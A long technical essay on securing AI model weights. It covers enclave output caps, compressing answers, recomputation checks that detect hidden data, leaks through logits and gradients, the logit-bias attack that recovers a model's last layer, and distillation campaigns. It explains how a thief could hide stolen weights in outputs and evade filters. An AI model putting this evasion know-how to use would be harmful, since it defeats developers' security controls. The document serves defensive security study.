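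The most robust limit is a cable or transmitter that physically can't send data faster than the limit. It works even if the thief controls every computer on both sides. Ordinary network equipment is much too fast, though. The slowest common speed for office networks is ten megabits per second, at which 1 TB takes about nine days and 100 GB takes less than a day. RAND's SL4 limit of 12,700 bits per second is slower than a dial-up modem from the mid-1990s. A serial line at 9,600 bits per second would allow about 38 GB a year.

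A narrow cable also can't carry unused capacity over from quiet hours to busy ones. If the busiest hour needs ten times the average rate, the developer has to install a cable that can handle that rate, and a thief can then run it at full capacity all night. A sensible arrangement would be a device that enforces the yearly total, followed by a cable with just enough capacity for the busiest hour. If the device failed, the cable would still limit how fast a thief could copy the weights.

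Exceptions are a weakness of all three methods. Someone will eventually want to move a large file out quickly, and if staff can lift the limit temporarily, a thief can try to do the same. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this by sending large transfers on encrypted physical media and prohibiting direct network connections between enclaves. Loading a model into an enclave needs no exception, because an output cap doesn't restrict incoming data.

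These limits cannot stop someone from installing a second cable or carrying out a disk. A strict cap makes physical theft more attractive by comparison, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a thumb. Redwood Research therefore imagines a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, power and cables. Guards would search everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff would work in groups of about five and watch one another.

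### When the dangerous model is small

Under a percentage limit, copying the weights takes equally long for a model of any size, but a smaller model is allowed less output. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, so a limit of 5% a year allows about 890 bits per second. The same limit allows a model with 7 billion parameters 89 bits per second, which is slower than RAND thinks one person can read. Useful answers from the two models are about the same length, so no cap could both protect the smaller model and let even one person read its answers continuously.

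If the developer kept the limit at 50 GB a year instead, a thief could extract the smaller model, stored at 4 bits per parameter, in 26 days. An enclave that holds several models therefore needs a cap based on the smallest one that would be dangerous if stolen. Developers often make small versions of their best models because they are cheaper to run, and keeping one in the same enclave could undo the protection that the large model gets from its size.

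This problem already affects companies that adapt a published model to their own needs. Often the only secret part is an adapter, a small set of additional weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a 100 MB adapter used by a team whose normal work sends out 1 GB a day. If output were capped at that level, a thief could copy the adapter in 2.4 hours. The company therefore has to protect the adapter as it would a key, by controlling who and what can read it.

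## Serving users under an output limit

In RAND's SL4 example, the 1 TB model can send out at most 12,700 bits per second in total, including its answers to customers. If software sends each token as a 17-bit number instead of as letters, the limit allows about 750 tokens a second. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second for each user could then serve about 15 people at once.

### Greenblatt's comparison

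Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2024 proposal for upload limits, argued that a commercial service might still fit within them. He suggested that all the text a developer's best model ever writes may be about as large as the model itself. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers had the model write vastly more than that, the developer would have done better to use more computing power for training. Greenblatt therefore expected lifetime output to be at most ten or a hundred times the training text, and possibly much less.

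This is a loose bound. At its upper end, the model would write 2,000 tokens for every parameter, and the text would be thousands of times larger than the weights. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen more cautiously describes the estimate as placing the sizes of the text and the weights within a few orders of magnitude of each other. The argument also covers only a developer's best model. Developers train their cheaper models on far more text than the rule recommends because they expect to serve them at high volume.

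Greenblatt checked the estimate against a public figure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2024 that the company generated 100 billion words a day. Greenblatt guessed that GPT-4 produced a tenth of those words, or about 2 trillion tokens in six months, and that its compressed weights took up 1 TB. At 17 bits per token, that text would fill about 4 TB. He hoped that compression could reduce a token to 0.1 bits, which would shrink the text to 25 GB. A year of GPT-4's output would then be 50 GB, which is the limit in RAND's SL4 example for a model of that size.

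Greenblatt also considered a future GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights, which could write a short book for everyone on Earth while sending out only about 10 TB of compressed text. Open-weight models have not grown nearly that fast. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.56 TB. He later wrote that his proposal had become somewhat less compelling because developers were moving to smaller models that do more computing for each answer.

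### Dividing the service among sites

GPT-4's output in Greenblatt's example averages 127,000 tokens a second, which is 170 times the SL4 limit without compression. Today's largest services are far bigger. Google reported processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, twice as many as in May, and the volume has probably grown since. That total covers all of Google's models and includes input, which doesn't have to leave a data centre. If a tenth of it was output, the models produced about 37 million tokens a second.

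A developer that gave each site its own SL4 limit would need about 50,000 sites to serve that volume. An intruder with access to all of them could copy the whole terabyte in three and a half hours. Even at GPT-4's volume, which would need 170 sites, he could copy it in 43 days instead of 20 years.

Dividing the service therefore helps only if the sites don't share flaws. The developer would have to give them different software, suppliers and staff, which is hard even with two sites. If it can't, it has to reduce the total output or accept a higher limit.

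### Keeping text inside

Many models write a long passage of reasoning before their answer, and the user often doesn't need it. Removing the reasoning inside the enclave leaves more of the output limit for answers. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, the same limit allows ten times as many answers. This partly offsets the trend that worried Greenblatt, since a small model that reasons at length may still send out little text. The user can no longer check how the model reached its answer, though a short summary could restore some of that ability.

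How software packages the answers also matters. Chatbots usually send text as the model writes it, a few tokens at a time. An ordinary internet packet starts with at least 320 bits of addresses and control data, so sending one token per packet would waste 95% of the limit. Greenblatt suggested a purpose-built protocol that collects about ten tokens from each of perhaps 128 conversations and sends them together, so users would see the text arrive in small bursts.

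### Compressing the answers

A compression program saves space by using few bits for what it can predict. Language models predict text very well, so a small one makes a good compressor. The enclave and a server outside it both run the same small model. For each token of the answer, the small model calculates a probability p, and arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ p bits to encode that token. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015 bits. The server outside makes the same predictions and uses them to recover the exact text.

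*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* uses Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, to compress real chatbot conversations. The compressed text was 18% of the size of the plain token numbers. The researchers then trained adapters for ten topics, such as programming and fiction, and used the one that matched each conversation. This halved the size to 9%, or about 1.4 bits per token.

That is still 14 times Greenblatt's target. His colleague Fabien Roger had got below one bit per token, but with weak models that always output their top-scoring token, which makes text easier to predict. Greenblatt thought that reaching 0.1 bits would require training the large model to write text that the small one can predict.

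A developer can reduce output further by changing the text before compressing it. When the researchers asked Anthropic's large model Opus to rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible, the rewrites were about a quarter as long. They compressed less well because they were harder to predict, but their compressed size was still only a little over half that of the compressed originals. Choosing the most compressible of several answers had little effect on accuracy. The researchers tested only competition mathematics and short programming tasks, where a correct answer can be terse, and did not measure clarity or completeness.

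The table applies these savings to answers that are originally 1,000 tokens long, under a limit of 12,700 bits per second. The last row is for a method in which the large model only answers ten yes-or-no questions.

| What crosses the boundary | Bits per answer | Answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 36,000 | 30,000 |
| Token numbers | 17,000 | 65,000 |
| Exact text, compressed with a small model | 1,400 | 780,000 |
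| Brief rewrite, compressed | 600 | 1.8 million |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | 110 million |

Exact compression would reduce the capacity GPT-4's service needs from 170 times the SL4 limit to 14 times. Google's service would still need about 4,000 times the limit.

Exact compression also requires both copies of the small model to calculate identical probabilities, but different chips, or even different workloads on the same chip, round numbers slightly differently. One mismatch can garble the rest of the message. The researchers propose restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

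### Ten bits from a stronger model

The largest savings come when the large model writes no text and only answers yes-or-no questions. In the researchers' experiment, Anthropic's small model Haiku solves a problem and writes ten such questions about its solution, such as whether a certain step is correct. Opus answers each with one bit, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't count toward the output limit because they only travel into the enclave. The enclave can also run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions.

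This suggests a layered service, in which stronger models have tighter output limits. The strongest model stays in the enclave and sends out only single bits, while a weaker one outside talks to users and writes the full answers. The design assumes that theft of the weaker model would do little harm. The researchers acknowledge that layers may add nothing if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous.

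*Haiku to Opus* reports that ten bits recovered 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. These figures overstate Opus's contribution. The researchers also had Haiku answer its own questions, which requires no second model and no output from an enclave. The table shows how many problems Haiku got right after revision, counting only those that Opus could solve and Haiku initially couldn't.

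| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | 85 | 29% | 28% |
| Competition geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| Advanced competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
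| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7% | 8% |

Across all 557 problems, Opus's answers raised the share from about 19% to 21%. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it couldn't in a real service.

When Opus also wrote the questions, the results rose to 52% in programming and 13% on the expert questions. But the questions would then have to leave the enclave, which would take far more than ten bits. The researchers included this version to estimate what a future small model might achieve if it asked better questions. For now, the method is a clever demonstration that can't replace the strong model's own answers. It also can't supply facts the small model lacks, such as the first five decimals of the square root of 17.

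### Checking answers by recomputing them

Compression reduces the space that legitimate answers need. A developer can also reduce how much stolen data fits into an answer, and then allow more output with the same protection.

Karvonen proposed a simple version in 2024. A small language model checks all outgoing text and blocks or flags any that it rates as too improbable, such as weights written out as strings of digits. Many false alarms are acceptable, because even if the developer let through 100 MB of flagged text a day, a thief who used all of it would need 20,000 days to copy 2 TB. But a thief can avoid the filter by hiding data in natural sentences, for example by choosing between "big" and "large".

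*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which Karvonen co-wrote with Roy Rinberg and others in 2025, describes a stricter check. Software normally chooses each token according to the model's probabilities, using random numbers determined by a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should therefore get the same answer. If a thief swaps a word to hide a bit, the answer will differ from the expected one.

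A verification server receives a log of questions, answers and seeds. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each question and answer, calculating the probabilities for every position in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer. It then repeats each random choice with the logged seed and compares the result with the token that the user received.

An answer with no hidden data doesn't always match exactly, because of the same rounding differences that disturb compression. In the researchers' experiments, rounding left more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens. The server therefore estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and a little noise, and flags the unlikely ones. The thief can hide nothing at a position where only one token is acceptable, and one bit where two are. Adding up the base-2 logarithms of the number of acceptable tokens at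 each position gives the most bits he can send without setting off the check, however he encodes the data.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. With the largest, Qwen3-30B, a thief could hide less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum amount of data, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day could take a day without the check and more than 200 days with it. If a 100 GB copy were enough, the theft would take about 20 days with the check.

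At GPT-4's volume in Greenblatt's example, 0.5% of 17 bits per token is about 11,000 bits per second, slightly under the SL4 limit. The check could therefore in principle protect an uncompressed service of that size about as well as the limit would. At Google's volume, the same share would let a thief copy a terabyte in about a month.

The benefits of compression and verification overlap. Verification limits hidden data to about 0.085 bits per token, whether or not the developer compresses the text. That is 0.5% of an uncompressed token but 6% of one compressed to 1.4 bits. If compressed answers filled the SL4 limit, verification would therefore slow the thief about 16-fold instead of 200-fold. Copying even 100 GB would still take more than 30 years, with the service sending out 780,000 answers a day.

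The false-alarm rate is under 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions. At 0.01% per token, roughly one in ten honest answers of 1,000 tokens would contain a false alarm, and at 1% almost every one would. Either way, the developer can't treat a single flag as evidence of theft and has to look for patterns across users or machines. The researchers leave open how best to do this, because they don't know how a thief would spread out the data.

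The server can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages contained stolen data, a sample of 460 would include at least one such message with 99% confidence, and a sample of 12,460 would include at least a hundred. The thief must not be able to predict which messages the server will check.

The thief must not control the seeds either, or he could try one after another until an honest answer happened to contain the bits he wanted. He controls the inference machines, but he must not have access to the logs or the verification server. That server also holds a copy of the weights, but it only has to report its verdicts, so the developer can limit its output much more tightly. The researchers also assume that the thief has no side channels, such as the timing of replies.

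They acknowledge further limits. They didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models in which a small model drafts text for the large one. Some versions accept more than one token at a position. Performance declined slightly with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens. A thief might also find prompts that leave more choices open than ordinary conversations do. Verification therefore justifies a somewhat higher output limit, but not removing the limit, because a narrow cable restricts output even if the logs are falsified.

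### Pictures, speech and agents

The figure of 17 bits per token applies only to text. Sending a one-megabyte picture would use the whole SL4 limit for more than ten minutes. A voice call at 24,000 bits per second needs almost twice the limit, and a video stream at five million bits per second needs about 400 times the limit.

A developer can keep the dangerous model's output within the limit by having it send only text to separate servers that produce the pictures and sound, as Brown and colleagues suggest. A hundred-token description of a picture takes 1,700 bits. Speech at 150 words a minute takes less than 60 bits per second as text.

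Separate models don't help when the protected model produces the images or audio itself. Karvonen suggests that weak models could compress and decompress such output, and perhaps also filter it, but he considers images and audio harder than text. A listener might not notice small changes in a voice, so a thief has more room to hide data there than in a sentence.

Agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, write for hours, and no one reads most of the text. At 50 tokens a second each, 15 agents would reach the SL4 limit. With lossless compression, it would take about 180. Much of the text is reasoning that can stay inside the boundary. Commands to outside tools have to cross it, but the limit doesn't apply to the tools' replies.

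Moving the tools into the enclave would reduce output, but the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues keeps AI-written experiments outside it, so each experiment uses some of the output limit.

The draft is meant for a laboratory without outside customers, so the output limit might matter little if only employees used the model. A thousand of them could share 65,000 uncompressed answers a day, or 65 each. But the laboratory is also close to automating its research, and 10,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second would produce almost 700 times what the SL4 limit allows. This makes the draft's suggestion of sending out only plans more important. That would work well if the strong model's advantage lies in choosing experiments, but not if it lies in writing difficult code.

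### What users would lose

The most serious objection to output limits is that they harm users, and *Haiku to Opus* concedes that strict limits can do this. A service at its limit has to delay answers, shorten them or turn users away, and it is most likely to reach that limit when many people need the model at once. Shortening also affects some users more than others. The researchers warn that choosing compressible answers may work against teaching explanations, multilingual text and restatements for people who need simpler wording. If a weaker model rewrites or reconstructs an answer, it may introduce errors, and the user might not know that another model wrote the text.

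Exact compression avoids the last two problems, because the user receives every word the strong model wrote. It requires extra computing and may add a short delay, but it seems the obvious first step for any developer that adopts a limit. Developers could also make brief answers optional and give a larger share of the output to users who need full explanations.

A developer can also apply the strict limit only to its most dangerous model and serve most requests with weaker ones. Many questions don't need the strongest model, and people who do need it may accept a quota or a higher price. This would make a limit tolerable for a specialised service with thousands of users, but not for a company that wants to offer its most dangerous model as a free chatbot to hundreds of millions of people. Even with compression, that company would have to rely mainly on verification and keeping intruders out.

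## What logits, activations, gradients and fine-tuning reveal

A chatbot's customers need only text, but researchers and engineers often also want the numbers the model computes to produce it, such as logits and activations. These can take up thousands of times more space than text, so a thief who has tampered with the software can hide more stolen data in them. They also depend more directly on the weights, so they can reveal part of a model even when the software works as intended.

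### The size of each output

Meta has published the architecture of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so anyone can calculate the size of its outputs. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 126 layers. Between layers, it represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, a length known as the hidden size. The table assumes 16 bits per number. The last column shows how much of each output a researcher could obtain under RAND's suggested quota of 1 GB a month.

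| Output | Data | Compared with one token of text | What 1 GB covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token of text | 17 bits | 1 | 470 million tokens |
| Probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens | 83 bytes | 40 times | 12 million tokens |
| Activations from one layer | 33 KB per token | 15,000 times | 30,000 tokens |
| Gradient for the input | 33 KB per token | 15,000 times | 30,000 tokens |
| All logits | 256 KB per token | 120,000 times | 3,900 tokens |
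| Activations from every layer | 4.1 MB per token | 1.9 million times | 240 tokens |
| Gradient for all parameters | 810 GB per training step | – | 0.1% of one gradient |

A researcher who saved the activations from every layer would use up a month's quota on about 180 words of text. Even that record would omit the other values the model computes inside each layer. Sending all the logits for a single token would take almost three minutes under the SL4 limit of 12,700 bits per second.

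### Why logits expose the last layer

The last step of a language model multiplies a list of activations by a table of weights:

z = Wx

Here x is the list of final activations, W is the last layer and z is the list of logits. In Llama, x has 16,384 entries, z has about 128,000, and W has a row for each token and a column for each entry of x. Every possible z is a sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by the matching entry of x. The logits can therefore vary in only 16,384 independent directions, which means they lie in a subspace with as many dimensions as the hidden size.

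In a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden size of two, the logits for each answer are a point in three-dimensional space, and all these points lie on one plane. Two answers are normally enough to determine the plane, and every later answer is a linear combination of those two. An observer who didn't know the hidden size could find it by counting the answers needed before new ones are all combinations of earlier ones.

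The columns of W lie in the same plane, so the observer also learns W up to an unknown linear transformation, G. The observer can't determine G because, for any invertible square matrix G, a model with the last layer WG and the activations G⁻¹x would produce exactly the same logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this ambiguity is unavoidable for the usual kind of language model. They note that rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits might remove it, because only one choice of G should then give properly rounded values, but finding that G may be too hard in practice.

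Carlini and colleagues tried the method on six open models, where they could check the result. For five of the models, their estimate of the hidden size was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and later found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They then tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed every size they found.

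| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers didn't extract the last layers of the three newer models, and they deleted the data from the other two. OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

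In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their measurement suggested a hidden size between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated it at 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would have inflated the measurement. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI did not always choose powers of two, since babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536.

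The last layer holds a small share of a large model's parameters. In Llama 3.1 405B it has about 2.1 billion, or 0.5% of the total, and in Kimi K3, with a vocabulary of 160,000 and a hidden size of 7,168, it would be about 0.04%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, because the calculations between them are nonlinear. A competitor could use the hidden size to estimate roughly how large a model is, but it is a single number, which is too little data for an output cap to protect.

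The method doesn't get around an output cap either. Recovering Llama's last layer takes at least 16,384 full lists of logits, or 4.2 GB, the same size as the layer itself at 16 bits per parameter. Obtaining arbitrary numbers requires receiving about as much data as they contain, whether they are copied from a file or calculated from outputs.

### How the providers responded

In 2024, OpenAI's and Google's services returned the probabilities of a few top tokens rather than full lists of logits. They also offered a "logit bias", a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of tokens they choose. Honest users need this setting, for instance to stop a model from using certain words. An outsider could combine the two features to reconstruct the rest of the logits.

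OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers had suggested that providers replace the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack and still serve some honest users. Providers could also forbid using the bias and the probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Adding noise to the logits would work too, but might make the model less useful. The researchers also made GPT-2 Small look as if its hidden size were 1,024 by adding fake dimensions to its last layer.

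Finlayson and colleagues thought hiding the probabilities would only make their method more expensive. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated a cost of about $500 with probabilities and $16,000 without. Removing the logit bias option would be effective, because they knew of no way to recover full logits from a service that lacks it. But they argued against any change, since the same method lets customers check whether a provider has secretly altered or swapped a model. This is a fair point about a commercial service, where the leak does the developer little harm.

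The leak has since narrowed but not closed. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's service still offers logit bias and the top token's probability, and uses such information to recover hidden prompts. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), common services return at most 20 probabilities per token. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes slightly altering the logits to conceal the hidden size. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies in theory how someone could copy a simplified kind of model in full through queries. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI services, still cites the result by Carlini and colleagues for exact extraction from a large commercial model.

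Logits also reveal things about the user's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, details the user hadn't asked about in an input. This is mainly a privacy problem, but it is another reason to send out as few logits as possible.

An enclave can avoid most of these leaks by choosing each token inside the boundary and sending out only text. RAND's SL3 example would allow logits even for public users, which seems more permissive than necessary. Researchers who need logits could get them under a quota. The developer could also give these researchers the last layer and send 16,384 activations per token instead of 128,000 logits. This would cut the output eightfold but would disclose 0.5% of the weights.

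### Activations from inside the model

Carlini and colleagues could recover only the last layer because they saw only the model's outputs. Someone who also sees the activations before and after each layer can try to recover each layer separately, which is much easier. Internal activations therefore reveal more than logits do.

A cap on output still helps, because recovering the weights from activations takes a lot of data. Each of Llama's 126 layers has about 3.2 billion parameters, and one token supplies 16,384 numbers per layer, so an observer would need at least 200,000 tokens to have as many numbers as unknown parameters. Across all layers, the activations for that many tokens fill about 810 GB, the same size as the weights at 16 bits. This assumes that the observer knows nothing about the weights at the start and wants to recover them all exactly, so a rough copy might take less.

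Tampered software is probably the greater danger. Activations look like noise, and changing the last bit of each one would hardly affect most research. A thief could hide 16,384 bits per token this way in the activations of a single layer, compared with 0.085 bits in text that the developer checks by recomputing it. Rounding activations before they leave the enclave removes some of the room for hidden data. Calculating averages or other summaries inside the enclave removes much more, and research platforms that run experiments next to the weights take this approach.

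### RAND's forward and backward functions

RAND proposes two functions for trusted researchers, which run the model forwards to its final layer and backwards to a gradient for the input. With them, a researcher can invent any loss that depends on the model's output, calculate it on an ordinary computer, and find out how to change the input to reduce it. This is enough to measure which words in a question influenced the answer, search for inputs that make the model misbehave, or train a few artificial input vectors that steer the model without changing its weights. The functions don't show the intermediate layers.

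This division of work also rules out the trick that RAND warns about, a "loss" equal to one chosen weight. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for the input is

Jᵀg

where g is the gradient that the researcher sends in, and J is a table of how strongly each number in the input affects each number in the final layer. The enclave needs only g, so it never runs the researcher's loss function, and that function can't refer to the weights. If it could, copying a trillion weights at a thousand calls a second would take 32 years. But RAND's SL3 benchmark doesn't require an output cap on certified functions, and a thousand such streams in parallel would finish in 12 days. The enclave can still offer a penalty on large weights as a fixed option that returns nothing.

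The two functions are harder to certify than a text interface. For a single linear layer, J is W, so the backward function would return a sum of the rows of W, each multiplied by a number the caller chose. A few thousand calls would reveal the whole layer. In a deep model, the result mixes all the layers, and no known method can separate them at this scale. However, Carlini and colleagues describe earlier research in which access to gradients was enough to copy a small two-layer network almost perfectly. They say such methods fail on commercial language models for several reasons, including the models' size, their more complicated structure and their token-only input. RAND's functions accept vectors and return gradients, which removes the last of these obstacles.

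Activations and gradients also take up a lot of data. With Llama's dimensions, each token produces 33 KB in each direction of the calculation if the forward function returns activations. A terabyte would leave the enclave after about 15 million tokens, compared with 470 billion tokens of plain text. Brown and colleagues used 50 million tokens just for a short repair training of a small model, so an ordinary fine-tuning project could send out more data than the weights contain. Hiding one stolen bit in each number would leak more than 60 GB per terabyte, over half of the 100 GB that RAND's advice gives as the effective size of the 1 TB model.

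Researchers would also need Llama's table of input vectors, one for each token, to turn text into input the forward function accepts. That table is another 0.5% of the model. A function that looked up the vectors inside the enclave wouldn't keep the table secret, because someone could call the function once for every token.

RAND's restriction to trusted researchers is therefore important, but a developer should probably cap the output of these functions too. For fine-tuning, a cap would be much less of a burden if the enclave offered a fixed set of loss functions and ran the whole training step internally, without returning the gradients.

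### Parameter gradients and adapters

A gradient for all the parameters is too large to pass through any useful output cap, and training produces a new one at every step. Parameter gradients also reveal much of the same information as activations, because a linear layer's gradient is the product of the activations entering it and an error signal coming back. Anyone who has the starting weights and every later update can add them up to get the finished model.

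A fine-tuning service doesn't need to send out any of this. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer gets back a name for the new version and progress figures such as the training loss. The fine-tuned weights stay with the company, and the customer uses them through the same interface as any other model.

Some customers want to download the result. A common form of fine-tuning, LoRA, makes this look safe, because it leaves each original table of weights W alone and learns a small correction:

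W + AB

A is a tall, narrow table and B is a short, wide one. If W has 16,384 rows and columns, it contains 268 million numbers. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, together they contain 524,000, or 0.2% of that. A downloaded adapter reveals the dimensions of the layers it changes and how training altered them, but it doesn't contain W, which it needs to run.

The remaining risk comes mostly from how much data adapters hold and how hard they are to check. A 100 MB adapter holds as much data as 47 million tokens of text, and nobody can tell by inspecting it what its numbers should be. To check that tampered software hasn't hidden pieces of the weights in it, the developer would have to repeat the training and compare the results. Because the gradients used to train adapters depend on W, a customer who ordered thousands of adapters trained on specially chosen data might also learn something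 about the model, although the amount can't exceed the size of the files. The developer should either keep adapters in the enclave or count every download against the cap. A limit of 50 GB a year would allow 500 adapters of this size and no other output.

An outsider may be able to detect a fine-tuned layer without downloading anything. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that if LoRA changes the last layer, the subspace of the logits should shift in a recognisable way, but they left an efficient test to future work. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier researchers extracted the secret final layer of models whose main part was public.

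### Distillation: copying behaviour instead of weights

A rival can imitate a strong model without learning any of its weights by using distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The resulting model has different weights and often a different architecture. To make it, the rival needs a reasonably good starting model, the computing power to train it, and accounts for querying the strong model, but no access to the enclave.

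In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives the figures for each company. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Anthropic linked 12 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

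The last two columns of the table show how long each campaign would take under RAND's SL4 limit for a 1 TB model if each answer were 1,000 tokens long and the distiller used the whole limit.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Time without compression | Time with lossless compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February report) | 150,000 | 2 days | 5 hours |
| Moonshot AI (February report) | 3.4 million | 7 weeks | 4 days |
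| MiniMax (February report) | 13 million | 7 months | 17 days |
| DeepSeek (July 2026) | 12 million | 6 months | 15 days |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | 151 million | 6 years | 6 months |

An output cap strict enough to protect the weights would slow down the largest distillation campaigns, but only by slowing down every customer. If the cap stays the same, compressing outputs doesn't make the weights easier to steal, but it helps distillers as much as honest users because distillers want the answers themselves.

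American security agencies made similar accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. These claims come from the affected company and its government, and some details in the advisory are inconsistent. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 not until that August.

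How much distillers gain is also uncertain. *From Models to Services* cites research which found that imitation mostly copies a model's style and seldom its knowledge or abilities. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company couldn't measure the gains precisely but called them "meaningful" and "substantial" (Fox News, *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). Both may be true, because the recent campaigns were much more selective than simple imitation. They concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, and Alibaba's accounts all used the same prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning. Removing the reasoning before the output leaves the enclave would reduce the amount of output and deprive distillers of some of their best material.

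Limits on each account do little against this. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total, and Alibaba's averaged about 470 per account per day, a rate that a programmer with an automated assistant might also reach. Developers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, as RAND's SL3 benchmark requires. Anthropic's countermeasures include stricter checks on high-risk accounts and software that recognises attempts to extract reasoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. These are harder to recognise as part of a campaign because they come from real people.

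The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This could work, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. If the account were blocked instead, the customer would at least have a reason to complain.

Successful distillation weakens the commercial case for an expensive enclave, since a rival can get part of a model's value by querying it. It weakens the safety case less, because a distiller gets no answers to the requests the model refuses, whereas a thief with the weights can remove the refusals and use all of the model's capabilities. Anthropic warns that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is a serious concern, but the copies should still be weakest in the areas where the original refused requests.

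## Studying a model's internals on a remote server

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its answers. They read its activations, change them and see how the output changes. Activations take up far more space than text, but the researcher often wants only a single number calculated from them. If the server that holds the weights does the calculation, only that number has to leave the server. Researchers already work this way on a public service, though the weights it holds are not secret.

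The service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, which researchers use through a free software package called NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe both in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). They wanted to help academics study large models, which few universities can afford to run. They compared new models with those studied in 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. In 2019–2020, the typical new model was 2.7 times as large as the typical model under study, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

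### From code to a returned value

NNsight first loads a skeleton of the model onto the researcher's computer. The skeleton lists every layer and the dimensions of every table of weights, but not the weights themselves. The researcher then writes an experiment in PyTorch, a library for building and running AI models, as if the whole model were on that computer.

NNsight records the instructions in an intervention graph instead of carrying them out. Each operation in the graph is a simple step, such as adding two lists of numbers. Links called getters take values out of the model's calculation, and setters put changed values back. NNsight can test the graph with placeholder values to catch mistakes, such as mismatched list lengths, before the experiment uses any GPU time.

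The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. The server queues it for the right model, which is already loaded, then runs the model on the researcher's prompt. Whenever the calculation reaches a point the graph refers to, the server carries out the requested operations and continues with the changed values. The graph can't contain loops, so a value from a late layer can't alter an earlier layer in the same run. The server returns only the values the researcher marked with a "save" command.

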